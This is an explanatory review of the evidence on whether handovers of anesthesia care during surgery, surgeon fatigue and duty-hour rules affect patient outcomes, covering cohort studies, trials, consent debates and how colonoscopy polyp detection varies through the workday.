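A 2018 study of Ontario health records covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery between April 2009 and March 2015, limited to types of operation that usually last at least two hours. A handover counted as complete if the first anesthesiologist left for good and a second finished the case. Replacement anesthesiologists in Ontario must submit a particular billing code to be paid, so the records should miss few handovers. Complete handovers occurred in 5,941 operations (1.9%), and the share had reached 2.9% by the last year.

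Within 30 days, 44% of patients with a handover died, had a major complication or returned to hospital, compared with 29% of those without one. But the two groups differed in many ways. Operations with a handover averaged 321 minutes, compared with 199 for the rest, and 42% were urgent, compared with 27%.

The researchers used weighting to make the groups comparable. They estimated each patient's probability of having a handover from age, illnesses, the type, urgency and length of the operation, the hospital and the anesthesiologist's experience. They then weighted each patient by the inverse of the probability of what actually happened. A patient with a one-in-ten chance of a handover counted as ten patients if it happened and as 1.1 if it did not. After weighting, operations in the two groups averaged 207 and 200 minutes.

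The gap in outcomes shrank by about half, to 6.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1), or about one more patient in 15. The weighted rates were 35.9% with a handover and 29.1% without. Deaths were also more common after a handover (3.9% against 2.7%).

### A randomized trial in Germany

*Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022) reports HandiCAP, a trial of 1,817 patients at 12 German centers. The patients had serious illnesses and were due to have major surgery of at least two hours. Researchers randomly assigned them to have a complete handover or to keep the same anesthesiologist throughout.

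The same kind of composite outcome occurred in 30% of patients with a handover and 33% of those without, a difference of 2.5 percentage points in favor of handovers (confidence interval, 6.8 points lower to 1.9 points higher). There were 19 deaths in the handover group and 30 in the other. Both differences could be due to chance. Serious complications occurred in 22% of each group.

The trial's interval ends at a rise of 1.9 points and the Ontario interval starts at 4.5, so chance probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

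The typical handover in the trial came 144 minutes after the start of anesthesia, in a case lasting 267 minutes. The trial included no surgery at night or at weekends, according to notes that Rethinking Clinical Trials published from a seminar by the lead researcher, Melanie Meersch-Dini. Most of the departing anesthesiologists had therefore worked on the case for less than two and a half hours, during the day, and were probably not very tired. The trial mainly tested whether a handover does harm and hardly tested whether replacing an exhausted anesthesiologist helps.

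German staffing may also have made handovers less harmful. An anesthesiologist stays in the room while a more senior one supervises three or four rooms, so a supervisor who knew the patient may have remained after the handover. Physicians in Canada typically look after one patient directly.

### Why long operations attract handovers

The disagreement could also come from how handovers arise in ordinary practice. *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium*, a study of elderly patients in intensive care, describes hospitals where day-shift anesthesiologists worked from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. and handed over any operation still running between 3 and 4 p.m. The next shift handed over any operation still running at 10 p.m. On this schedule, an operation due to end at 2 p.m. has a handover only if it is delayed.

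The hypothetical gallbladder operations in the discussion of operating time show how handovers can be associated with complications without causing them. Of 1,000 operations, 800 took an hour and 200 took two hours, some because of bleeding. Suppose that handovers had no effect on complications and that every operation began 80 minutes before the end of a shift. All 200 long operations would have a handover, and none of the others would. Complications would follow 12% of operations with a handover and 6% of those without.

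Adjusting for the length of the operation, as the Ontario researchers did, removes only part of this distortion. Suppose two operations both take five hours. The first was expected to take that long, so it probably started at 8 a.m. and finished well before the shift change. The second was expected to take two hours and started at noon, but it ran long because the patient bled. Only the second had a handover, and it was also riskier. The Ontario researchers did not adjust for starting time or blood loss.

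The types of complications that increased in Ontario also suggest that handovers tended to occur in difficult operations. After weighting, unplanned returns to the operating room were 2.4 times as common with a handover, bleeding 2.1 times and serious wound breakdown 1.9 times. Prolonged use of a breathing machine, which is closer to the anesthesiologist's work, was only 11% more common. An anesthesiologist can affect bleeding, through fluids and body temperature for example, but a change of anesthesiologist seems unlikely to nearly double serious wound breakdown.

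Some of the excess could come from complications that led to a handover. The researchers counted a handover if the code appeared on the day of surgery or the day after. A patient who bled on the evening of surgery and went back to the operating room could have had the handover during the second operation.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The Ontario study would imply that changing the anesthesiologist causes 12 deaths per 1,000 patients. *Implementation and adoption of SOAP-M and SBAR at a German anesthesiology department* cites a rate of about 7 deaths or serious complications from anesthesia per million healthy patients having planned surgery. The Ontario patients were much sicker, and anesthesia can contribute to complications that nobody attributes to it, but the gap is still large.

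Part of the remaining difference may be real. Patients handed over at the end of a shift have also spent hours in the care of someone who was tiring, and the Ontario data cannot separate the effect of those hours from that of the handover. Off-hours handovers may also be more dangerous than those in the trial, because the replacement may be tired too or looking after another patient.

A better trial would enroll operations that are still running when a shift ends and randomly assign the anesthesiologist to stay or leave, both of which already happen in hospitals.

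### Pooled results

Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined 13 observational studies and the German trial, covering more than a million patients. Based on eight of these studies, they report that handovers raised the risk of a composite of death and complications by 44% (relative risk 1.44, confidence interval 1.23 to 1.69).

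| Patients | Operations with a handover | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 927, bowel surgery, US | 43% | 1.44 (1.09 to 1.91) |
| 313,066, major surgery, Ontario | 1.9% | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.32) |
| 121,077, non-cardiac surgery, US | 40% | 1.09 (1.05 to 1.12) |
| 135,810, non-cardiac surgery, US | 39% | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.10), per handover |
| 12,111, inpatient surgery, US | 21% | 1.05 (0.92 to 1.19) |
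| 140,754, inpatient surgery, US | 8% | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.02) |
| 78,321, children's surgery, US | 7% | 0.92 (0.75 to 1.13) |
| 1,772, major surgery, Germany (randomized) | Half, by assignment | 0.89 (0.72 to 1.10) |

*Results for death or complications, and in some studies readmission. The Ontario figure is a relative risk and the others are odds ratios.*

The pooled figure of 1.44 equals the highest result in the table, which comes from the smallest study, but an average of differing results must be lower than the highest. Zou and colleagues describe their figure as adjusted, but they seem to have pooled raw rates, which give a ratio of 1.48 in the Ontario study. If so, the 44% difference arises mostly because long and difficult operations have more handovers.

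Pooling the seven adjusted observational results in a standard random-effects analysis gives a ratio of about 1.09, with an interval of roughly 1.03 to 1.15. For patients with a 30% risk, this means a rise of a little under two percentage points, which is just inside the trial's interval. The trial is therefore inconsistent with the Ontario estimate but compatible with a small average harm. Unmeasured differences between patients could also explain an effect this small.

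*Anesthesia Care Handovers and Risk of Adverse Outcomes*, the fourth study in the table, shows how much adjustment can change the result. In that study, 9.4% of patients had a bad outcome when the attending anesthesiologist never changed, 13.9% after one change and 21.5% after three or more. The raw odds ratio for one change is about 1.56, but the adjusted ratio for each change was 1.07. Adjustment removed seven-eighths of the excess, and slightly better data might have removed the rest. In *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019) set out to measure the influence of factors such as other illnesses and the time of day. After adjusting for these, they found no clear effect of handoffs in the 12,111 patients in the table.

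Two studies of heart surgery, each with slightly over 100,000 patients, also differ. In *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, which used Ontario data, patients with a handover were 1.89 times as likely to die within 30 days (confidence interval 1.41 to 2.54), although Zou and colleagues list the ratio as 1.50. The US study put the odds ratio at 1.16 (1.01 to 1.32) after adjusting for the starting time and the condition of the heart. Handovers took place in 1.9% of the Ontario operations and 8.5% of the US ones, and a handover is more likely to be a sign of a problem where handovers are rare.

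Zou and colleagues meant to exclude temporary relief, in which a colleague covers a break and the original anesthesiologist returns. However, one of the studies they included counted any change of attending anesthesiologist, however brief, as a handover, so it probably counted some breaks as handovers.

In the study of 140,754 patients in the table, patients whose anesthesia provider had a break did slightly better than others (odds ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.89 to 0.98), while complete handovers made no clear difference. Breaks could help because the provider rests and then returns already knowing the case. But staff are more likely to take a break when the patient is stable, which would make breaks look beneficial even if they had no effect.

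### When surgeons replace surgeons

No trial or large cohort appears to compare patients whose surgeon was replaced during an operation with patients whose surgeon stayed. Such a study would be hard to interpret because a surgeon who calls in a colleague has often run into difficulty. The available evidence comes from operations planned for more than one surgeon.

Surgery for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, is the best-studied example. Two attending surgeons work at the same time, often on opposite sides of the spine. *Dual surgeon strategy for adolescent scoliosis better for patients*, in Becker's Spine Review, describes a study of 116 patients in which operations took 164 minutes with two surgeons and 257 with one. Patients with a single surgeon also lost more blood. Two surgeons spent a combined 328 minutes per operation, 28% more than one surgeon working alone, but each finished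 about an hour and a half sooner.

That study covered two centers, so differences between their patients or methods could explain some of the gap. Becker's Spine Review's *Are 2 spine surgeons better than 1 for deformity?* reports no significant difference in operating time or blood loss among 47 patients with severe curves, who might be expected to benefit most. By mid-2025, reviewers had found only seven studies, with 595 patients, of whether two surgeons are better than one in adolescent scoliosis. These studies don't test replacement, because both surgeons are present and neither has to learn the case from the other.

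Hospitals rotate surgeons in the longest operations. Cleveland Clinic's *Why teamwork was critical for our first total face transplantation* describes a 31-hour operation by a team of 11 surgeons. Before another face transplant, a 24-hour operation scheduled to start at about 3 p.m., many nurses and technologists went home in the morning to rest, according to Cleveland Clinic's *OR nurses play an important role in face transplant*. Penn Medicine's *Life Inside the OR* describes a long procedure in which, after months of preparation, smaller teams took turns, partly for their expertise and partly to relieve colleagues.

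These are hospitals' own accounts of single operations and don't compare outcomes, but they show that surgeons can share a very long operation when they plan for it. Each team has its own part, so relief can come between parts, and everyone has rehearsed the plan, unlike in an unplanned replacement at 2 a.m.

Studies of other staff are open to the same objections as the anesthesia cohorts. HealthDay's *Intraoperative Staff Turnover Linked to Procedural Inefficiency* (2023) reports on a study of 641 hip and knee replacements by five surgeons, in which operations were less efficient when operating room staff changed. Staff changes could slow an operation, but an operation that is already slow is also likely to have more of them.

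### Overlapping surgery

In overlapping surgery, the lead surgeon is responsible for two operations that run partly at the same time. The surgeon is away from each patient for part of the operation, usually while a resident or another colleague opens or closes. This resembles a handover, except that the surgeon goes to another operation instead of resting.

*Association of overlapping surgery with perioperative outcomes* compared 8,224 overlapping operations with 58,206 others. After adjustment, 1.9% of patients died in hospital after overlapping surgery and 1.6% after other surgery (difference 0.3 percentage points, confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). Complications followed 12.8% of overlapping operations and 11.8% of others (difference 0.9 points, confidence interval −0.1 to 1.9). Overlapping operations took 204 minutes and others took 173.

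Both outcomes were worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. The data are compatible with no effect on complications and with about one extra complication per 50 patients. The evidence for the extra half hour is much clearer. The added time could come from waiting for the surgeon to return or from a less experienced colleague working more slowly, and either way the patient is under anesthesia for longer.

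Among high-risk patients, 5.8% died after overlapping surgery and 4.7% after other surgery. Harvard Gazette's *With two major exceptions, overlapping surgeries are safe overall* (2019) reports that heart surgery patients also did worse, and that the researchers had no data on deaths or complications after patients left hospital. The surgeon's absence may therefore matter most for patients who are most likely to have problems while the surgeon is away.

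### Handover checklists

If handovers harm patients because information gets lost, hospitals could reduce the harm by making handovers more systematic. At present they can be very short. *Investigating Intraoperative and Intraprofessional Handoffs in Anesthesia* reports 16 anesthesia handovers in 35 filmed operations. Some were temporary and some permanent, and they lasted between 33 seconds and about seven minutes.

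A common handover format is SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). During the repair of a large artery, for example, the departing anesthesiologist might say that the surgeon has clamped the vessel (situation), that the patient has a weak heart (background), that a drug is keeping blood pressure stable (assessment), and that the newcomer should expect blood pressure to fall when the clamp comes off (recommendation). Zou and colleagues describe a longer checklist with eight parts and more than 24 items, which would take more than 33 seconds to complete.

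Researchers have mostly measured communication rather than patients' outcomes. A 2015 paper by Agarwala's group, *An electronic checklist improves transfer and retention of critical information at intraoperative handoff of care*, examined what the incoming anesthesiologist learned and remembered. *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, a pilot study of scrub and circulating staff, examined communication, team satisfaction and patient safety. Zou and colleagues cite stronger results from a recovery room checklist, with episodes of low oxygen becoming 5.6 times less frequent. But that handover happens after surgery, when the surgeon and anesthesiologist can both stop and talk.

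Two registered studies measure patients' outcomes. One, at Heidelberg, is listed by Syfrah (2020), a website that reproduces trial registrations. It planned to compare 300 patients treated before and after the hospital introduced an SBAR checklist. If 30% of patients had a bad outcome without the checklist, a study of that size would have 80% power only if the checklist cut that rate by about half. Its purpose was to estimate the effect for a larger study, and no results appear to be available.

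The other is a trial in Houston that planned to include 4,500 patients and was due to finish in May 2026 (listed in Syfrah 2024). It tests a handover aid built into the electronic patient record. Every four weeks, the researchers randomly decide which of two floors of operating rooms uses the aid, so lasting differences between the floors should largely cancel out. They are also testing whether the aid gives the two clinicians a better shared understanding of the case, and whether that improves outcomes. The trial has nine primary outcomes, including deaths, kidney injury and pneumonia. If the aid had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one reached statistical significance without a correction for multiple comparisons.

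Handovers did no detectable harm in the German trial, which limits how much harm a checklist could prevent in planned daytime surgery. None of the hospitals used a standard handover protocol, although the researchers told anesthesiologists what information to pass on. A checklist can help more at night, when the departing anesthesiologist may be too tired to remember everything. But it may also be harder to use properly then, and staff who go through too many checklists can stop paying attention to them. All the patients in the Houston trial have a permanent handover, so it will not show whether a good handover is safer than keeping a tired anesthesiologist.

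## Rest rules and telling patients

If a surgeon has been up all night before a planned operation, the hospital can postpone it or find another surgeon, so nobody has to take over halfway through. Nurok, Czeisler and Lehmann (2010), in *Sleep Deprivation, Elective Surgical Procedures, and Informed Consent*, argued that the patient should have a say in that decision.

### The argument from consent

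They describe a surgeon on call who answers the phone at 11 p.m., operates on a patient's bowel during the night and finishes as morning rounds begin. At 9 a.m. the surgeon is due to do a planned colostomy, which brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen. There is an argument for telling the colostomy patient that the surgeon had operated overnight.

1. Before planned surgery, a surgeon must tell the patient about any material risk and obtain consent.
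2. Lost sleep impairs surgeons, and their patients have more complications.
3. Most patients say they would want to know that their doctor had been awake for 24 hours, and many would ask for someone else.
4. The surgeon's lack of sleep is therefore a material risk, and the patient should choose whether to go ahead, postpone or have a different surgeon.

Patients who go ahead would sign a form on the day of the operation, in front of a witness. The proposal does not cover emergencies. A planned operation on a new patient does not have to begin, so the usual defense of long hours, that a tired doctor who knows the patient is better than a rested one who doesn't, does not apply.

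In Czeisler, Pellegrini and Sade's *Should Sleep-Deprived Surgeons Be Prohibited From Operating Without Patients' Consent?* (2013), the sleep researcher Czeisler makes the legal argument for telling patients. He writes that most jurisdictions have moved from asking what a reasonable physician would disclose to asking what a reasonable patient would want to know. On this view, the duty to disclose depends on what patients consider significant, even if scientists still disagree about the harm. Surgeons must already disclose impairment from alcohol, and he compares 24 hours awake to a blood alcohol level of 0.05% to 0.10%. He also thinks asking a sleepless surgeon about fitness to operate is as pointless as asking a drunk customer about driving home.

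Nurok and colleagues regard consent as a stopgap. They would prefer hospitals to ban planned surgery by acutely sleep-deprived surgeons and anesthesiologists, and to give patients whose operations are canceled priority for a new date. They acknowledge that this rarely happens because patients have arranged time off, surgeons may lose income or cases to colleagues, and the hospital pays for an empty operating room.

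Their evidence of harm is weaker than it looks. They rely on the study by Rothschild and colleagues for an 83% increase in complications when surgeons had less than six hours' opportunity to sleep. That figure compares them with surgeons who had more time to sleep after night work. Compared with days without night work, the increase is only about 25%. Pellegrini, who argues the other side, mistakenly treats the 83% as a comparison with days without night work.

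They also cite the experiment by Van Dongen's group to argue that tired surgeons cannot judge their own impairment. But people in that experiment lost track of their decline mainly over many short nights, and the surgeon in the 9 a.m. case has missed one whole night. The experiment gives less reason to doubt this surgeon's self-assessment than that of a surgeon who has slept five hours a night all month, and the proposal would not clearly cover the second surgeon.

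### The surgeons' reply

The American College of Surgeons, the main US professional body for surgeons, responded in the same issue of the journal. According to Orthopedics Today's *Surgeons criticize editorial calling for sleep deprivation policies* (2011), its leaders called the editorial timely and wanted better training on fatigue, but objected that compulsory disclosure would remove the "judgmental latitude" surgeons need to decide whether they are fit to operate. In their letter they also claimed, less carefully, that "many surgeons could successfully complete" the colostomy "with or without a good night's sleep." A Society of Hospital Medicine blog quoted this claim, and the blogger, an internist, replied that a tired doctor can also misjudge a problem that looks simple.

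Pellegrini, who signed that letter, made his case more fully in the 2013 debate. He accepted that sleep loss impairs performance in the laboratory but argued that nobody had shown a consistent effect on patients. Without such evidence, he saw no natural limit to what surgeons would have to disclose, since a sick child, a failing marriage or money worries can also distract them. He thought it inhumane to tell patients just before surgery, when they are most vulnerable, and leave them to choose between a surgeon they trust and a stranger.

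He also argued that consent is the wrong remedy even if the harm is real. A surgeon who feels unfit should withdraw, and a hospital that knows the risk is high should forbid the operation, whether or not the patient would sign. Airlines ground exhausted crews rather than asking passengers to accept them. The comparison with alcohol supports him, because no hospital would let a drunk surgeon operate even if the patient agreed. Nurok and colleagues also think the hospital should carry the responsibility, but they still disagree with him about whether patients should have the information in the meantime.

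Other organizations were divided. The Orthopaedic Trauma Association thought surgeons should tell patients about sleep deprivation, but it opposed government rules, which it feared would reduce access to emergency care in small communities. The American College of Cardiology warned of more malpractice suits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician Groups Respond to Call for Sleep Deprivation Disclosure*.

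The American College of Surgeons' *Statement on Peak Performance and Management of Fatigue* (2014) rejected strict regulation as impractical and possibly harmful because of the loss of continuity and the risks of handovers. Those risks matter less for an operation that has not started, though a substitute surgeon would still have to learn the case. The College also acknowledged that people often misjudge their own sleepiness, so it is hard to rely on the surgeon's judgment alone to keep patients safe. It now holds hospitals jointly responsible for preventing fatigue.

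### What patients say they want

The main survey behind the proposal is *US public opinion regarding proposed limits on resident physician work hours* (Blum, Raiszadeh and colleagues, 2010). Interviewers telephoned 1,200 American adults, 56% of the eligible people they reached. In the survey, 81% thought patients should be told if a resident treating them had worked for more than 24 hours. If their own doctor had been awake that long, 85% said they would feel anxious and 80% said they would want a different doctor. Respondents thought residents worked shifts of about 13 hours, and only 1% approved of shifts longer than 24 hours.

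The survey was mostly about residents, and its researchers included staff of a residents' union and of Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for shorter hours. In an earlier poll cited by Czeisler, 86% of respondents said they would probably be anxious if their surgeon had been on duty for 24 hours, and 70% said they would probably ask for another surgeon.

In the same poll, 60% thought it unlikely that the operation would go well. In the US registry study, about 94% of patients avoided death and major complications whether or not their surgeon had operated overnight. A surgeon who disclosed only the lost sleep would therefore leave many patients greatly overestimating the risk, so the worry about alarming them has some basis. The surgeon could correct this by also giving the figures. Nobody seems to have asked how many patients would still want another surgeon after hearing them,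 or if switching meant waiting a month.

People who are already in hospital may feel differently. AHRQ PSNet's *How do hospitalized patients feel about resident work hours, fatigue, and discontinuity* describes a survey of inpatients at three types of institution. Most were not concerned about either fatigue or changes of doctor. Patients' level of concern was related to how much they trusted their doctors.

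### What the outcome studies would have to show

To justify telling patients about a surgeon's lack of sleep, the studies would have to show an increase in risk large enough to affect a reasonable patient's choice. Taken at face value, Rothschild's figures show the complication rate rising from 4.9% to 6.2%, or about one extra complication in 77 operations, and many patients would probably want to know that. The two large studies of surgeons who had worked overnight make an average rise that large very unlikely, but they cannot exclude it after a night with no sleep.

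A ban needs stronger evidence because it delays operations, which can also harm patients. Suppose that a night's work caused one extra death or major complication in 420 operations, an effect probably too small for the US registry study to detect. A hospital would have to postpone 420 operations to prevent one such event, and patients would gain nothing overall if the delay seriously harmed one in 420 of them. That much harm is unlikely for a slow-growing hernia, but delaying cancer surgery by several weeks might do more harm than the surgeon's tiredness. Priority rescheduling is therefore essential to the ban that Nurok and colleagues propose.

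Surgeons who want to decide for themselves whether they are too tired to operate would have to show that they decide well. Good results from the operations that went ahead are not enough, because the records omit those that tired surgeons canceled. Researchers would need to know how long each surgeon had slept, whether the surgeon operated, and the outcome. If surgeons who had slept for two hours canceled no more often than those who had slept for six, there would be little evidence that surgeons take their fatigue into account.

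Sleep deprivation has to be defined before any of these studies can be applied. Model legislation endorsed by the Sleep Research Society would apply to physicians who had been awake for 22 of the previous 24 hours. The post-call surgeons Quan and colleagues observed had slept five hours on average, so most of them would not have had to disclose anything under that definition.

### Limits on working hours

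The rules differ sharply between countries and between grades of doctor.

| Doctors | Weekly limit | Longest shift | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US residents | 80 hours on average | 28 hours | Condition of accreditation for training programs |
| US attending surgeons | None | None | Voluntary standards since March 2026 |
| EU residents and employed specialists | 48 hours on average | Usually 13 hours | Law, with exceptions |

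*Limits on doctors' working hours.*

A private accrediting body sets the US limits on residents' working hours, which appear in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *National Study of Resident Physicians Suggests Need for Federal Work Hour Guideline* (2023). Penn Medicine's *Duty Hour Policy* shows how a surgery department applies them. Residents may be on call in the hospital no more than every third night on average. Call from home is exempt from that rule, but any hours spent in the hospital count towards the 80-hour weekly limit. The limits still allow very little sleep. A petition by Public Citizen cites a 2023 study in which residents slept about 2.5 hours during shifts of more than 24 hours, and not at all during 14% of them.

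Attending surgeons set their own limits. KFF Health News' *Rest Assured, Surgeons' Late-Night Work Doesn't Cause Patients Harm, Study Says* mentions a 2009 survey in which only 55 of 136 surgeons limited continuous work to 30 hours or less.

The European Working Time Directive covers employees, including hospital specialists and residents, but not self-employed surgeons. It requires 11 hours of rest in every 24, which leaves 13 for work. Countries may let individuals agree to exceed the 48-hour weekly limit, and may allow longer shifts if staff rest afterwards. The Danish surgeons in Amirian's simulator study, for example, were working 17-hour shifts.

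### What shorter shifts did for patients

US accreditors limited residents to 24 hours of continuous duty in 2003, with up to six more for certain tasks, and first-year residents to 16 hours in 2011. They later dropped the 16-hour rule because of concerns about extra handovers and inflexible schedules. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, reviewed 108 studies of such changes, eight of them randomized trials.

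In the pooled results, shorter shifts were associated with 11% lower odds of death within 30 days (odds ratio 0.89), in both surgical and other specialties. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Most studies compared patients before and after a rule change without adjusting for other differences, so any general improvement in hospital care would look like a benefit of shorter shifts. When the reviewers left out studies that spanned more than five years, the odds ratio outside surgery became 1.00. The randomized trials alone showed no sign of a benefit, with a relative risk of death of 1.02 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.05). Complications in surgical patients hardly changed (odds ratio 1.04, confidence interval 0.88 to 1.22).

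Trials that counted errors had different results. In one that Czeisler describes, first-year residents in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of more than 24 hours than on one with shifts of up to 16 hours. Most of the errors were slips, in which the doctor knew what to do but failed to do it.

The FIRST trial, the most relevant to surgery, randomly assigned surgical training programs to standard or more flexible shift limits. Daitch and colleagues count it among the studies in which shorter shifts made no difference to complications. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How tired should you surgeon be* criticized the researchers for not fully informing patients or residents about the trial's risks.

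In one trial, residents on shorter shifts lost about as much sleep as those on longer shifts and were about as alert. Residents still seem to have benefited from the 2011 limits, after which first-year residents had 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp objects.

Brigham and Women's Hospital also reports a survey of more senior residents, 4,826 in all. Those who worked up to the permitted weekly limit had about three times the risk of a medical error or preventable patient injury as those who worked roughly European hours. The residents reported their own errors, and months with long hours may also have had sicker patients, so the threefold figure probably overstates the effect of fatigue alone.

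None of this transfers easily to attending surgeons. An attending can correct a tired resident, but often nobody more senior is there to correct the attending, which would make an attending's fatigue more dangerous. But attendings also have more experience and more control over their schedules, as one of the Ontario researchers told KFF Health News. Limiting residents' shifts also means handing sick patients to another doctor every day, while postponing a planned operation requires no handover. The lack of benefit in the residents' trials is therefore weak evidence against a rule for planned surgery.

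### Hospital measures

The most direct measure is to schedule no planned operations for surgeons after a night on call, as some hospitals already do. Pellegrini supports such rules if each group of surgeons sets its own, strict where nights are busy and looser where surgeons usually sleep. When planned operations do follow a night on call, the cause is often administrative. According to *There's the rub*, hospitals have often drawn up call rosters and operating lists separately. A hospital that coordinated the two could place call nights before clinic or office days and lose little operating time.

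Larger hospitals can separate emergency surgery from planned surgery. In the acute care surgery model, an attending surgeon covers emergencies for a 12-hour or 24-hour shift with no clinic or planned operations. The American College of Surgeons says that studies report shorter times to surgery under this model, but the gain could come from having a surgeon free, so it is weak evidence about fatigue. Small hospitals may have only one surgeon on call. Banning that surgeon from planned operations after every call night would cancel many operations even when the surgeon had slept undisturbed. For these hospitals, Nurok and colleagues would rely on easy rescheduling, or on asking patients to consent again, after the occasional night of poor sleep.

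A backup surgeon can take over a morning list or a second emergency, but no study seems to have compared hospitals with and without one. Protected naps have better support in principle, since laboratory volunteers who napped kept up their performance better, though they were groggy on waking. In 2008 the US Institute of Medicine proposed that residents on 30-hour shifts have five hours set aside for sleep, but the American Medical Association opposed the idea. Czeisler notes that being on call disturbs sleep even if nobody phones. A nap therefore helps most when someone else answers the calls, which for an attending surgeon means having a backup.

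All of these measures require enough staff. Daitch and colleagues report that some Israeli hospitals in a 2023 trial of shorter shifts for residents returned to 24-hour shifts because they had too few doctors.

In March 2026 the American College of Surgeons (2026) published its first workplace standards for surgeons. They cover call schedules, operating time and inpatient numbers, among other things, and treat flexibility after heavy call as a patient safety issue. According to *Understanding Unionization and Proposing Standards to Improve the Workplace* (Turner, 2026), they include formulas for the workload of overnight call. More than a dozen other medical associations are preparing their own versions.

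The College had opposed prescriptive rules twelve years earlier, and these standards remain voluntary. The lead author told Behind the Knife's *Sustainable Surgical Practice* that he and others proposed the standards after the College discussed unionization, which he felt conflicted with surgeons' professionalism and autonomy. The College's summary does not cover telling patients. Hospitals will probably adopt the standards at different times, so researchers could compare patients before and after each change. Daitch and colleagues recommend a stronger version of that design for studying residents' hours, with hospitals switching in random order.

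## Polyp detection across the day in colonoscopy

Complications are an imprecise measure of a surgeon's attention, which is one reason the dispute over rest rules is hard to settle. Colonoscopy offers a more direct measure. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while searching the bowel wall for polyps, small growths that are easy to miss behind a fold or under residue. The endoscopist usually removes polyps during the procedure, and a laboratory determines their type. Adenomas are the polyps that can turn into cancer.

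An endoscopist may do six or more similar colonoscopies in a day, and the polyps found in each can be counted. Researchers can therefore compare the same doctor's first and last procedures, with larger samples than most kinds of surgery allow.

### The adenoma detection rate

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Suppose an endoscopist examines 200 patients and finds one adenoma in 30 of them, two in 12 and five in 8. The rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%, and the total is 94 adenomas. An endoscopist who stopped looking after the first adenoma in each patient would have found only 50 but would have the same rate. Some researchers therefore also count adenomas per colonoscopy. Others use the polyp detection rate, which includes harmless polyps.

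The rate matters because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer in the years after a colonoscopy. *Current Status and Future Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* cites a study in which each extra percentage point was associated with 3% fewer later cancers and 5% fewer fatal ones. If that relationship is causal and compounds, a fall of five points would mean about 16% more later cancers. But the study compared endoscopists with one another, and a doctor who misses a few tiny adenomas late in the day may not put patients at the same risk as one who always searches poorly.

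The detection rate also depends on the patients. Older people and men have more adenomas, so if more of them are scheduled in the morning, the morning rate will be higher even if the endoscopist searches equally well all day.

### Studies of the decline

HealthDay's *Morning Colonoscopies Found to Yield More Polyps* describes a study of 477 patients by Chan's group at the University of California, Los Angeles. Colonoscopies that started by 8.30 a.m. found 27% more polyps per patient than later ones, and the yield fell hour by hour. The difference was 0.19 polyps per patient, according to NS Medical Devices, so early patients averaged about 0.9 and later ones about 0.7.

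Lee, Iskander and colleagues (2011), in *Queue Position in the Endoscopic Schedule Impacts Effectiveness of Colonoscopy*, used polyp detection as a stand-in for fatigue, which is hard to measure directly. In 1,083 colonoscopies by 28 endoscopists, detection fell by 4.6% with each hour of the day and by 5.4% with each procedure the endoscopist had already done, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The hourly figure would compound to a fall of about 31% over eight hours. The two figures can't be added, because the hour and the number of procedures rise together and probably reflect much the same decline.

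In another single-hospital study that NEJM Clinician describes, 20 gastroenterologists found polyps in 48.6% of patients before 9 a.m. and 34.0% after 4 p.m.

Much larger studies found a smaller decline or none. *Endoscopist fatigue estimates and colonoscopic adenoma detection in a large community-based setting* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 76,445 colonoscopies by 126 gastroenterologists. The odds of finding an adenoma were the same in the afternoon as in the morning (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.03), and the same after the highest number of earlier procedures as on the first procedure of the day (0.99, 0.94 to 1.04). At a detection rate of 30%, the first interval rules out an average afternoon fall of more than about one percentage point.

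*Adenoma detection rate falls at the end of the day* covers 86,624 colonoscopies. Endoscopists found adenomas in 29.9% of their first four patients of the day, 30.2% of the next four and 27.2% of patients from the ninth onward. This is compatible with the 2017 result, because the gastroenterologists in that study did a median of six procedures a day, so they seldom reached a ninth.

The small studies probably overstate the decline because of chance and selective publication, as the small simulator studies may have done. However, Freedman, Harari and colleagues (2011) reported steady detection through the workday in *The detection of premalignant colon polyps during colonoscopy is stable*, and *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* reported the same at a British hospital that also ran evening lists. Overall, the evidence suggests that detection rates fall little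 over the day for endoscopists with ordinary workloads, but may drop a few percentage points at the end of very long lists.

### Patients, preparation and haste

Where detection does fall, the endoscopist's fatigue is only one possible cause. *Adenomas are detected more often in morning than in afternoon colonoscopy* (2009) used the records of more than 9,000 colonoscopies. According to an accompanying editorial, reported in Fox News' *Morning colonoscopy may catch more polyps*, the morning patients were older on average and included more men and more people with previous polyps. Each of these differences would raise the morning detection rate.

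Bowel preparation may also explain differences in polyp detection across the day. Patients drink a strong laxative before the procedure because residue in the bowel can hide polyps. Gurudu, Ratuapli and colleagues, in *Quality of bowel cleansing for afternoon colonoscopy is influenced by time*, attribute the higher failure rate of afternoon colonoscopies mainly to poor cleansing. When patients finish the laxative the evening before, residue has many more hours to build up again before an afternoon procedure than before a morning one. Hospitals can correct this by having patients take the last dose on the day of the procedure, but that would not reduce the doctor's fatigue.

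Endoscopists may also hurry as the day goes on. In the study of 86,624 colonoscopies, the time they spent withdrawing the camera fell from 11.6 minutes for the first patient to 9.6 minutes for the ninth. The researchers doubted that mental or physical fatigue explained the lower detection at the end of the day. However, detection held steady for the first eight patients even as withdrawal times fell, so shorter withdrawals do not necessarily mean more missed adenomas.

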